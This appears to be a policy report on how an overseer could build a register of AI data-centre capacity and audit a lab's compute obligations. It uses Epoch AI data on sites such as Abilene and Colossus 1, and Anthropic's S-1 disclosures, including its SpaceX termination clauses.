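Epoch AI's public database is a useful template for a register. It has linked tables for sites, dated observations and chips, because a site's address stays the same while its power, chips and user can change. For example, xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and satellite images from the next month showed no major changes at the site. A register with a single undated field for the user could have recorded only one of the two companies.

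"Owner" is also ambiguous. In Epoch AI's tables it means the owner of the chips, while on a building permit it usually means the owner of the building. The sample entry below, for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, lists these roles separately. Most of it comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Field | Entry for Abilene |
|---|---|
| Names in use | Stargate Abilene; Crusoe's data centre at the Lancium Clean Campus |
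| Location | Abilene, Texas, with street address and coordinates |
| Building owner | Joint venture of the developer Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Chip owner | Oracle (confident) |
| User | OpenAI (confident) |
| IT power | 618 MW confirmed, 206 MW estimated |
| Facility power | About 1.2 GW |
| Power supply | Grid and on-site gas |
| Chips | About 400,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s (estimated) |
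| Stage | Buildings 1–6 online; buildings 7–8 probably online |
| Sources and date | Oracle's earnings call, state building filings, satellite images; November 1, 2026 |
| Access | Who may see each field |

The words in brackets follow Epoch AI's practice of marking each owner and user as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Even counting the speculative names, Epoch AI lists a user for only 71 of its 96 sites. An overseer with legal powers can identify many of the missing users by asking the chip owner.

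### Eight stages and the proof for each

The register should give a site's stage according to documents, because companies use words such as "operational" loosely.

| Stage | What has happened | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has stated a plan | Press release or investor call |
| Land held | A company owns or leases the land, or has an option on it | Deed, lease or recorded option |
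| Power requested | The developer has asked for a stated amount of power | Large-load request, or air permit application for on-site turbines |
| Power contracted | A supplier has a duty to deliver the power | Signed electricity or gas supply agreement |
| Under construction | Work has begun on the ground | Building permit and a dated satellite image |
| Powered | Electricity reaches the building | Utility's connection notice or meter readings |
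| Chips installed | The computers are in place and pass their tests | Delivery and test records from the chip owner |
| In use | The customer has accepted the capacity and runs work on it | Acceptance certificate, first bill and metered load |

A site comes online when the customer accepts working chips, normally between the last two stages. Other stages can overlap. At Abilene, builders began clearing land in May 2024. OpenAI reported that the first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025, although the interior of Building 1 was not due to be ready until September. The register therefore needs to record a stage for each building as well as for the campus.

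Abilene also shows how weak the evidence is without documents from the companies. Building permits listed March 2026 as the planned completion date for Buildings 3 and 4, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Both looked complete on satellite images that month, but Epoch AI saw fewer cars parked beside them than beside the two working buildings. It estimated that they came online in late May. Cleanview reported that they were still not online in June, based on a press release from Crusoe. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer.

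Epoch AI assumes that the last two buildings took as long to fit out as Building 3, and so estimates that they came online on November 1. Oracle gave no date for them on its September call. An overseer should count their 206 MW separately from the confirmed figure and ask Oracle for the acceptance record.

### Converting gigawatts into computers

Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. If a site has 1 GW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.25, then

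IT power = 1,000 MW ÷ 1.25 = 800 MW.

The other 200 MW goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives default ratios of facility power to computer power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so a gigawatt of facility power leaves about 710 to 830 MW for computers. At Abilene the ratio is nearly 1.5. Companies often publish a lower ratio (PUE), such as Google's 1.09 for 2025, but that is a yearly average, and cooling equipment needs the most power on the hottest days.

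Cost per gigawatt also depends on which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's average of $44 billion per gigawatt counts only the servers' power. For IT power, which also includes networking and storage, Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's 8 GW of IT power in Ohio would therefore cost about $304 billion, nearly $50 billion less than if the server figure were used.

To compare the register with a utility's sales, an overseer has to convert capacity into energy. A facility drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a one-gigawatt site would be expected to use 5.3 to 7.0 terawatt-hours. Much lower sales could mean that the site opened late, generates its own power or has idle chips.

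### Checking chip counts against power

When a company publishes both a chip count and a power figure, dividing one by the other is a quick test of whether they describe the same thing. Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. That works out at

300,000 kW ÷ 220,000 chips ≈ 1.4 kW per chip.

A chip's share of IT power includes the rest of its server and the network, so it is well above what the chip draws alone. Epoch AI's records for the site in September 2024 show 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power, which is also about 1.4 kW per chip. Anthropic did not specify whether its 300 MW was facility or IT power, but the power per chip suggests it was IT power. If it were facility power, a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.25 would leave only 240 MW for the computers, or 1.1 kW per chip, which is too little for H100 servers.

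Independent counts are close to Anthropic's. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimate that the site has roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, 30,000 newer chips, and about 300 MW of power. Epoch AI starts from the same total of 230,000 chips and estimates 340 MW. Anthropic described both of its figures as minimums, so the gap between them and the independent estimates is no reason for suspicion.

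The test can show when figures cover different sites. Anthropic's contracts with xAI and its parent SpaceX cover about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and the neighbouring Colossus 2, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Dividing the 300 MW at Colossus 1 alone by that number would give an implausible 0.9 kW per chip.

Power supply gives another check. Cleanview lists 300 MW of grid power at Colossus 1, about 198 MW of gas turbines and about 120 MW of batteries. The batteries only store electricity, so the site can draw just under 500 MW continuously. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW of IT power would require 410 to 480 MW at the default ratios, which is within that limit.

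Power use per chip changes with each generation. Abilene's newer Nvidia chips take about 2.1 kW each, so 800 MW would run about 390,000 of them, compared with nearly 590,000 at the Colossus 1 ratio. The 390,000 newer chips would still do more computing. The register should record the type of chip, because a chip count alone is not enough to infer computing capacity.

### One campus in six announcements

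Every company involved in a campus has reason to announce it, and each describes its own part. The table shows the capacity someone would get for Abilene by adding up the press coverage.

| Who announced it | What the figure covers | Figure | What matching shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, January 2025 | First phase at Abilene | 206 MW | Buildings 1 and 2, IT power |
| Developer, March 2025 | Whole campus | 1,200 MW | Buildings 1–8, facility power |
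| Developer and landlord, May 2025 | Whole campus, with new financing | 1,200 MW | The same eight buildings |
| Lab and partners, September 2025 | All Stargate sites | Nearly 7,000 MW | A running total that includes Abilene |
| Chip maker and lab, September 2025 | Future data centres for OpenAI | 10,000 MW | No location |
| Cloud company, September 2026 | Capacity delivered at Abilene | 618 MW | Buildings 1–6, IT power |

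The total is about 20,200 MW, but the campus has 824 MW of IT power. To remove the duplicates, an overseer first groups the figures that share an address. The landlord's notices never named OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) mentions only a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant", so a search for the lab's name would miss it. But the notice gives the city, eight buildings and 1.2 GW, which match the plan in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). The 206 MW in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) equals two buildings of 103 MW each, and Oracle's 618 MW equals six. Four of the announcements therefore become one entry, with facility power and IT power in separate columns.

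The 7 GW is harder to place because it is a total for the whole Stargate programme. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW, which brought the programme to over 5 GW, CIO Dive reported. Two months later, new sites brought it to nearly 7 GW, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Adding the three numbers would count some capacity more than once and give 16.5 GW for a programme of nearly 7 GW. An overseer should use such totals only to check the sum of the individual sites. One of the new sites was at an undisclosed place in the Midwest, but by April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites by town or county, with over 9 GW of planned facility power in total.

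Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans* gave the location of Nvidia's 10 GW as "???". Some of that capacity may have been meant for sites already in the register, so it has to stay on a separate list, outside the total, until somebody names the sites.

Capacity can also be counted twice when chips and the buildings that house them are counted separately. Lenders have financed more than 1 GW of Google-designed chips for Anthropic and, separately, five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. Epoch AI explains that the chips will go into data centres such as these, so the two deals do not provide 2.4 GW. Anthropic's own list of compute deals includes a 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom and a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack. These may overlap too, but one is in gigawatts and the other in dollars, so measuring the overlap would require a list of sites.

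Matching can also make the opposite error and merge separate sites. OpenAI has a second campus 20 km from the first. Its developer calls it "Frontier", and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* also places it in Abilene. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart and share a chip owner or operator. The owner or operator condition matters at Abilene, where Microsoft has taken a 900 MW site next door after OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there.

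Dropped plans can stay in a database for months. DC Hub's *Oracle/OpenAI Stargate Abilene Expansion +600MW* still lists a dropped expansion for OpenAI as under construction. A register can avoid this by removing planned entries unless someone reconfirms them, perhaps every six months. Duplicate applications to the grid cause a similar problem in electricity forecasts.

### How outsiders find a site

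Large data centres are hard to hide in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. When its researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for recently cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Free, low-resolution images are enough to establish when land was cleared and roofs were built, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires paid images with a resolution of 30 cm or better.

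Permits provide information that images cannot. Diesel backup generators normally need an air permit, and the application often contains the address, the facility's owner, the number of buildings and blueprints. The generators' combined output is a rough guide to the site's peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak power. Tax agreements are useful because a county usually has to identify a property before exempting it. Epoch AI used one for Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas. Utility filings may give a project's size and region before anyone has cleared the land.

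Developers commonly buy land and apply for permits through a shell company, a legal entity with no other business. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for example, appeared in the state's utility case under the name of a subsidiary, Laidley LLC. Some states do not publish who owns such a company, so researchers compare mailing addresses, signatures and contractors across filings. One public tracker, whose sources appear in *Data Center Data Sources*, uses identifiers, ownership and location data from Wikidata, a free public database, to tell sites apart. It also uses facility registry numbers from the Environmental Protection Agency. An identifier is more reliable than a name because it normally stays with the site when the owner changes.

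### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) stops local officials from discussing a project with the public. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) describes one for a project near Boyce, Louisiana, which residents learned of only after a company had negotiated it with several local and state officials. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew of proposals more than a year before the public did. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) describes a bill to end the practice.

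An NDA rarely hides a large site permanently, because construction is visible. It mainly hides the project while a council is deciding on zoning, tax relief and water, when an objection could still change the outcome. It also delays the entries for land and power in a register.

Developers want that delay because a landowner who knows that a trillion-dollar company needs a particular field will raise the price, and a rival may bid for the same grid connection. They also argue that early disclosure could breach insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. These are good reasons for secrecy while a company is still negotiating for land, but they are much weaker once it owns the land and has asked a public body for something.

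Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to prohibit non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for data centres, but only Delaware's had passed its legislature by August 2026 (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Business groups have opposed the bills, and in September North Dakota's governor also spoke against one (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). The Wisconsin proposal would still protect trade secrets. Public Citizen, a campaign group, wants officials to report every data-centre NDA they have already signed. A list of these agreements would help an overseer even if the terms stayed secret, because it would show which councils to ask.

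### What Epoch AI's tracker covers and how accurate it is

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. It now covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Much of the increase comes from adding sites that already existed, so it doesn't measure the industry's growth.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. The database's coverage of planned capacity is less complete, because Epoch AI adds a future site only after construction has started, and most of its projections reach only two or three years ahead.

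For a site without published figures, Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

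Some estimates will be further off. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had already used those figures to adjust the model, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 360 and 700 MW.

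Epoch AI's published mistakes show how estimates made from outside a site can go wrong. Its researchers mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. In April 2026 it reported 0.6 GW of facility power in operation at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Oracle then posted that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 GW. The researchers had judged the buildings correctly from outside but wrongly assumed they were already running.

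Estimates of chips are less reliable than estimates of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November revision that cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45% but its estimated power by only 1%, because Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were inside. Power is hard to estimate for standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious external fans and the cooling model does not work on them.

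An overseer can use the tracker to find large sites and to notice when a company's account doesn't fit the evidence. But the tracker isn't accurate enough to justify a penalty or set an electricity rate, so the overseer should get meter readings and acceptance records for those.

### The dispute over publishing locations

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Six months later Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the three sites. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex.

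Shortly before the October strikes, a Ukrainian hacker group published an interactive map of Russian data centres. According to InternetUA's *Українські хакери "полюють" на датацентри РФ* (2026), the map gives an address, coordinates, status, capacity and confidence level for each location, all from open sources. A capacity register has nearly the same fields. It is unclear whether the map played any part in the strikes, since a military has other ways to find large buildings.

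Older evidence suggests that publishing a list of sites does little harm. In 2010 WikiLeaks released a secret American list of about 200 sites around the world that the State Department considered critical. The economist Daniel Arce later found no evidence that the release had led to attacks, according to SpaceWar's *WikiLeaks list did not lead to attacks* (2016). Mission Critical's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts only five reported incidents of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centres between 2006 and 2016. Both findings predate the recent drone strikes and the current public anger over data centres, so they offer limited reassurance now.

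An official list of large American sites seems to add little risk. Epoch AI already publishes street addresses for 82 of its 96 sites, and a hostile government could find the others from satellite images. Secrecy is more useful for the 20 to 30 MW sites that labs have been seeking, because they can look like ordinary buildings. It also protects details that are invisible from above, such as which cable or substation would shut down the whole campus if it failed. Some of these details are already public by accident. The air permit application for Abilene includes blueprints, so a carefully prepared list could reveal less than the county's files do.

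The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data-centre activity that draws on satellite images. Rivals who can pay therefore already know a good deal about where large sites are and how quickly they are growing. They are less likely to know the number and type of chips, the delivery schedule, or how a lab divides its capacity between research and customers. A lab has a strong commercial case for keeping those details confidential.

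### Designs between publication and secrecy

One compromise is a confidential register with public totals for each region. The European Union's reporting scheme for data centres works roughly this way. Its main drawback is that residents cannot learn from a national total how much water their local data centre uses. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured the clause that keeps each site's figures secret. The European Commission denied copying the industry's text word for word (AFP, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, 2026). In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026).

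Regional totals can also reveal the capacity of individual sites. Suppose a region has three sites of 1,000, 60 and 40 MW, and the regulator publishes a total of 1,100 MW. The owner of the 60 MW site can subtract its own capacity and learn that the other two have 1,040 MW between them, nearly all of it at the conspicuously large site. Statistical agencies withhold a total when too few companies contribute to it or when one company dominates it. AI campuses are so large that the regulator would often have to withhold totals under this rule. It could merge regions until no site dominated, but the totals would then be less useful for planning a local grid.

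A register split into public and confidential parts would avoid much of this problem for large sites. The public part would give each site's location, developer, stage and approximate facility power, for instance in bands of 250 MW. The confidential part, for regulators and committee staff, would hold chip counts, delivery dates, electrical layouts and unannounced users. A site would enter the public part when its developer first applied for a permit, a tax exemption or a grid connection, so a company could still negotiate for land in private. For smaller sites, the register could give only regional totals. The same rule may not suit sites abroad, where the risk of attack can be much higher.

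The confidential part would be a target for hackers and foreign intelligence services, so it should hold only what the regulator needs. For example, the regulator could leave electrical layouts with the utility and record only that it has inspected them. The public would also need a reason to trust entries it cannot see. An independent auditor could draw a random sample each year, compare it with meter readings and acceptance records, and publish how many entries were wrong and by how much.

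## Working out what a lab is bound to pay for

A capacity register can show which sites a lab expects to use, but not what the lab would owe if it needed less capacity. That depends on its contracts, and Anthropic has probably published more about its contracts than any other frontier lab. Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document that contains its prospectus, became public on October 26, 2026, and was amended on November 2, 10 and 17. The November 10 version listed $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic might not have to pay all of it, because some payments depend on a supplier delivering on time and others on whether another party can raise the money to build.

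A prospectus is strong evidence, but the government does not audit it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate. The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are also unaudited.

### Kinds of obligation

An auditor should sort a lab's obligations into categories before adding anything up.

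| Category | Meaning | Example from Anthropic | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | A duty to buy at least a set amount | $110.0 billion from Amazon | Firm, subject to exit clauses |
| Lease not yet commenced | A signed lease whose building or chips the lab has not received | $321.4 billion at June 30, 2026 | Firm if the landlord delivers |
| Option | A right to take more, with no duty to | Future generations of Amazon's chips | Zero until the lab uses it |
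| Estimate outside the commitments table | Expected spending with no fixed or minimum amount in the table | $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips | Separately, as a range |
| Guarantee | A promise to pay if somebody else does not | Up to $500 million for a provider's power contract | Separately, with the event that triggers it |
| Termination right | A right to end a contract early | 90 days' notice to SpaceX | Reduces the firm amount |

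Many purchase commitments are take-or-pay contracts, so the lab pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. The Google and Amazon contracts include a true-up, a payment to cover any shortfall. If Anthropic had spent only $100 billion with Google when the contract ended, it would owe the other $21.3 billion.

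Even these contracts allow cancellation in some cases. Anthropic can end the Amazon contract if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Microsoft must deliver its capacity in tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. The right to cancel undelivered tranches matters because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

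A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the asset. Until then, the company discloses the payments only in the notes to its accounts. Global Data Center Hub reported that Anthropic's payments due under leases that had not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later, with start dates between 2026 and 2028.

The estimate of $125–150 billion is for Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's table covers fixed and minimum amounts, so the company probably left the chips out because the contract doesn't yet fix a price or quantity. Anthropic could still be obliged to buy them at a price the companies will settle later, and an auditor should ask whether it is. The auditor should also check the size of the estimate, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion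 Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the payments outside the November 2 total at $150–175 billion. The extra $25 billion could be a further estimate or a reporting error.

Anthropic's $500 million guarantee covers the power bills of a colocation provider, a company that rents out data-centre space for other companies' computers. Anthropic pays nothing if the provider pays those bills itself. Adding the full $500 million to the firm total would therefore overstate what Anthropic expects to pay, but leaving the guarantee out of the record would hide the risk that Anthropic has to pay.

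### Why the June figures overlap

Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at June 30, 2026, up from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. After June 30, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. It is tempting to add these to the leases:

$265.6 billion + $321.4 billion + $245 billion = $832 billion.

Global Data Center Hub warns against this because the measures overlap. The October prospectus left the space for a combined total blank.

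Amended contracts are a likely source of double counting. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An overseer who counted the amendment as a new contract would record a total of $235.8 billion, although the amendment added only $6.8 billion.

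A contract can also be part purchase and part lease. Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of identified equipment, even when the parties call it a cloud service. The company then splits the payments between services and rent. Someone working from a list of deals without that split can easily count the whole contract in both categories.

A September total would also differ from a June total even if nobody had made a mistake, because Anthropic paid some of what it owed and signed new contracts in between. Anthropic filled in the blank on November 2 with $895.4 billion, covering its obligations at September 30 and those it signed afterwards. That is more than $832 billion, so new signings or newly counted items must have outweighed any overlap.

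### Five press totals for one lab

The press published several totals before Anthropic gave its own. In September Reuters described a confidential draft of the prospectus that put spending over the next ten years at $518 billion or more, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*.

On October 26 Forlini reported a total of $542–567 billion, which combined $417 billion of contracts with the $125–150 billion chip estimate. She described the $417 billion as a deal signed on December 31, 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. It lists only about $105 billion in purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started on that date. The $417 billion is more likely to be what Anthropic signed after its last audited year ended, in which case her total also left out older contracts.

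The same day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from four suppliers. The figure for the four suppliers matches the sum of their amounts in the October filing:

$114.5 billion (Google) + $110.0 billion (Amazon) + $44.9 billion (Microsoft) + $120.5 billion (SpaceX) = $389.9 billion.

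The SpaceX amount is a maximum, and Anthropic can cancel most of it, so "at least" is the wrong description. Kahn's higher total of up to $750 billion included chip leases. It is roughly the sum of his $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent on five-year chip leases, and the top of the $125–150 billion estimate.

Two days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is fairly close to the sum of the June figures and the later agreements. The totals published after October 26 all came from one document, and they differed by more than $200 billion mainly because each writer chose different categories. An overseer who quotes a total should therefore list the categories in it and give the date of the filing. It also helps to check the latest version, because Anthropic's own figure rose by $5.5 billion between November 2 and November 10.

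### When the payments fall due

According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before December 31, 2030, and substantially all of the remainder from 2031 through 2045. The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion, because it covers the whole period to the end of 2030 and the later payments make up the rest of the total. That reading gives the following schedule.

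| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $900.9 billion − $451.6 billion = $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

The largest payments fall due in about the three years after September 2027. Whether Anthropic's revenue will cover them depends on whether its demand forecast is right. Smaller payments continue for years afterward, and they make the total look larger than it is in today's money, because totals like this normally count a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due now. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, a dollar due in 19 years is worth about 33 cents today.

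The near-term payments are also more certain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter that compares companies' filings, found $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone can terminate. Only $4.3 billion of this was due by September 30, 2027. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) treats the $213.8 billion as part of the November 2 total, so the part without such conditions was at most

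$895.4 billion − $213.8 billion = $681.6 billion.

Conditional payments are still worth tracking because Anthropic's obligation can become firm if a landlord raises its financing and gets its permits, even if Anthropic announces nothing new.

### The SpaceX contract and 90 days' notice

A termination clause can shrink a headline figure dramatically. In June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing in Memphis. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that the full term would cost between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion. After an initial three months, however, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. From then on, the amount Anthropic was certain to owe at any time was only

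3 months × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion,

or about 8% of the headline. At signing the firm amount was somewhat larger, because Anthropic had to get through the initial three months before it could give notice.

The companies then enlarged the deal. The draft prospectus in September put it at up to $84.5 billion, and the October filing at up to $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. There are now at least two agreements, with non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. After those periods, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reported that the November 10 filing kept this right.

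Once both non-cancellable periods have ended, the firm amount will be three months of fees at $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion. It is larger for now because, counting from December 1, 2026, Anthropic must pay under both agreements until about early April and under one of them until the end of May. The total is between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements.

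Anthropic's total seems to count only the firm part of the SpaceX agreements, meaning the fees due before the earliest exit dates. In the November 2 filing, $69.8 billion was due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of that year has $45.8 billion of longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion of conditional ones, which leaves $19.7 billion. That is too little to cover a full year of SpaceX's fees, which would cost more than $30 billion, but it fits the roughly $16–25 billion Anthropic would owe if it paid only until the earliest exit dates. An auditor should confirm this with Anthropic, because counting the SpaceX agreements at their ceiling would add about $100 billion to the total.

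SpaceX can give notice too, so the clause also makes Anthropic's capacity less secure. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX could take back the chips for its own models or rent them to another customer. A capacity register should therefore show the earliest date Anthropic could lose the site.

The exit clause also helped keep the agreements out of public view. A listed company normally does not have to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends substantially on that contract. When SEC staff asked SpaceX about this, its lawyers replied that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with such dependence, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". In the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from a single customer, which SpaceX did not name in its filing. Bloomberg identified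 the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX may still be able to find other customers while chips are scarce, but the revenue share makes it harder to accept that the company does not depend substantially on the agreements.

A lab pays more for compute that it can give up at short notice. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Most of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX, whose largest customer paid it about $5.03 billion that quarter. A lab that insisted on a 90-day exit in every contract would avoid paying for idle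 computers but would pay more for the ones it used, which is a good reason for a growing lab to accept long commitments.

### Chips for five years and power for twenty

Anthropic leases chips through Broadcom for five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20. If it gave up the chips when the lease ended, it could still owe 15 years of payments for the building and its power. It could offset some of that cost by finding another tenant, if the contract allowed it.

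The lengths differ because chips become outdated within a few years, while a gas plant or a grid connection takes much longer to pay for. A lab does not want to choose in 2026 the chips it will use in 2040, and the owner of a plant or connection wants a customer for most of the payback period. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure data-centre space early and put off the larger spending on chips. It uses four families of chips and can fill a finished building with whichever suits it best.

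The headline total of $900.9 billion overstates Anthropic's firm obligations because it includes conditional contracts, but it probably understates the cost of keeping the sites working. A site with 20 years of power needs four successive five-year chip leases, and Anthropic has no reason to have signed the later ones yet. That probably explains part of the drop in average payments after 2030.

The terms of the long contracts can also push costs above the amount in a table. Anthropic's 20-year arrangements include escalators, which raise the payments every year. If the rent rises by 3% a year, the payment in year 20 is about 1.75 times the first, and the total is nearly 27 times the first year's rent. Multiplying the first year's rent by 20 would understate the total by about a quarter.

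Fuel costs are harder to forecast. At some planned sites, Anthropic will pay for the natural gas that runs the generators, with no cap on the price. A fixed minimum cannot account for that cost, so an auditor should ask for the expected volume of gas and calculate the bill at several gas prices.

Reported figures can also exclude interest. Forlini reported that the $125.2 billion of rent on the five-year chip leases does. With equal annual payments and an assumed rate of 6%, the cash payments would total about $149 billion. The auditor should check whether each figure in a lab's total includes interest before comparing it with another.

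### What outsiders can learn about OpenAI

OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish, and it is unclear whether the company has published a prospectus. A company can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially and does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. An overseer should search EDGAR, the SEC's free database of filings, before relying on press accounts.

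OpenAI's announcements give some terms, such as the length of its Ohio lease, but not the rent. Its published headline total for all its deals has changed over time, so any figure quoted should include its date.

Suppliers' filings are of limited use without the lab's own figures. Amazon's cloud division reported a backlog, or contracted revenue not yet earned, of about $578 billion at September 30. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum of $110.0 billion equals about 19% of that backlog. An outsider could work out that share only because Anthropic had published its side of the contract. Nobody could calculate OpenAI's share from a supplier's total alone.

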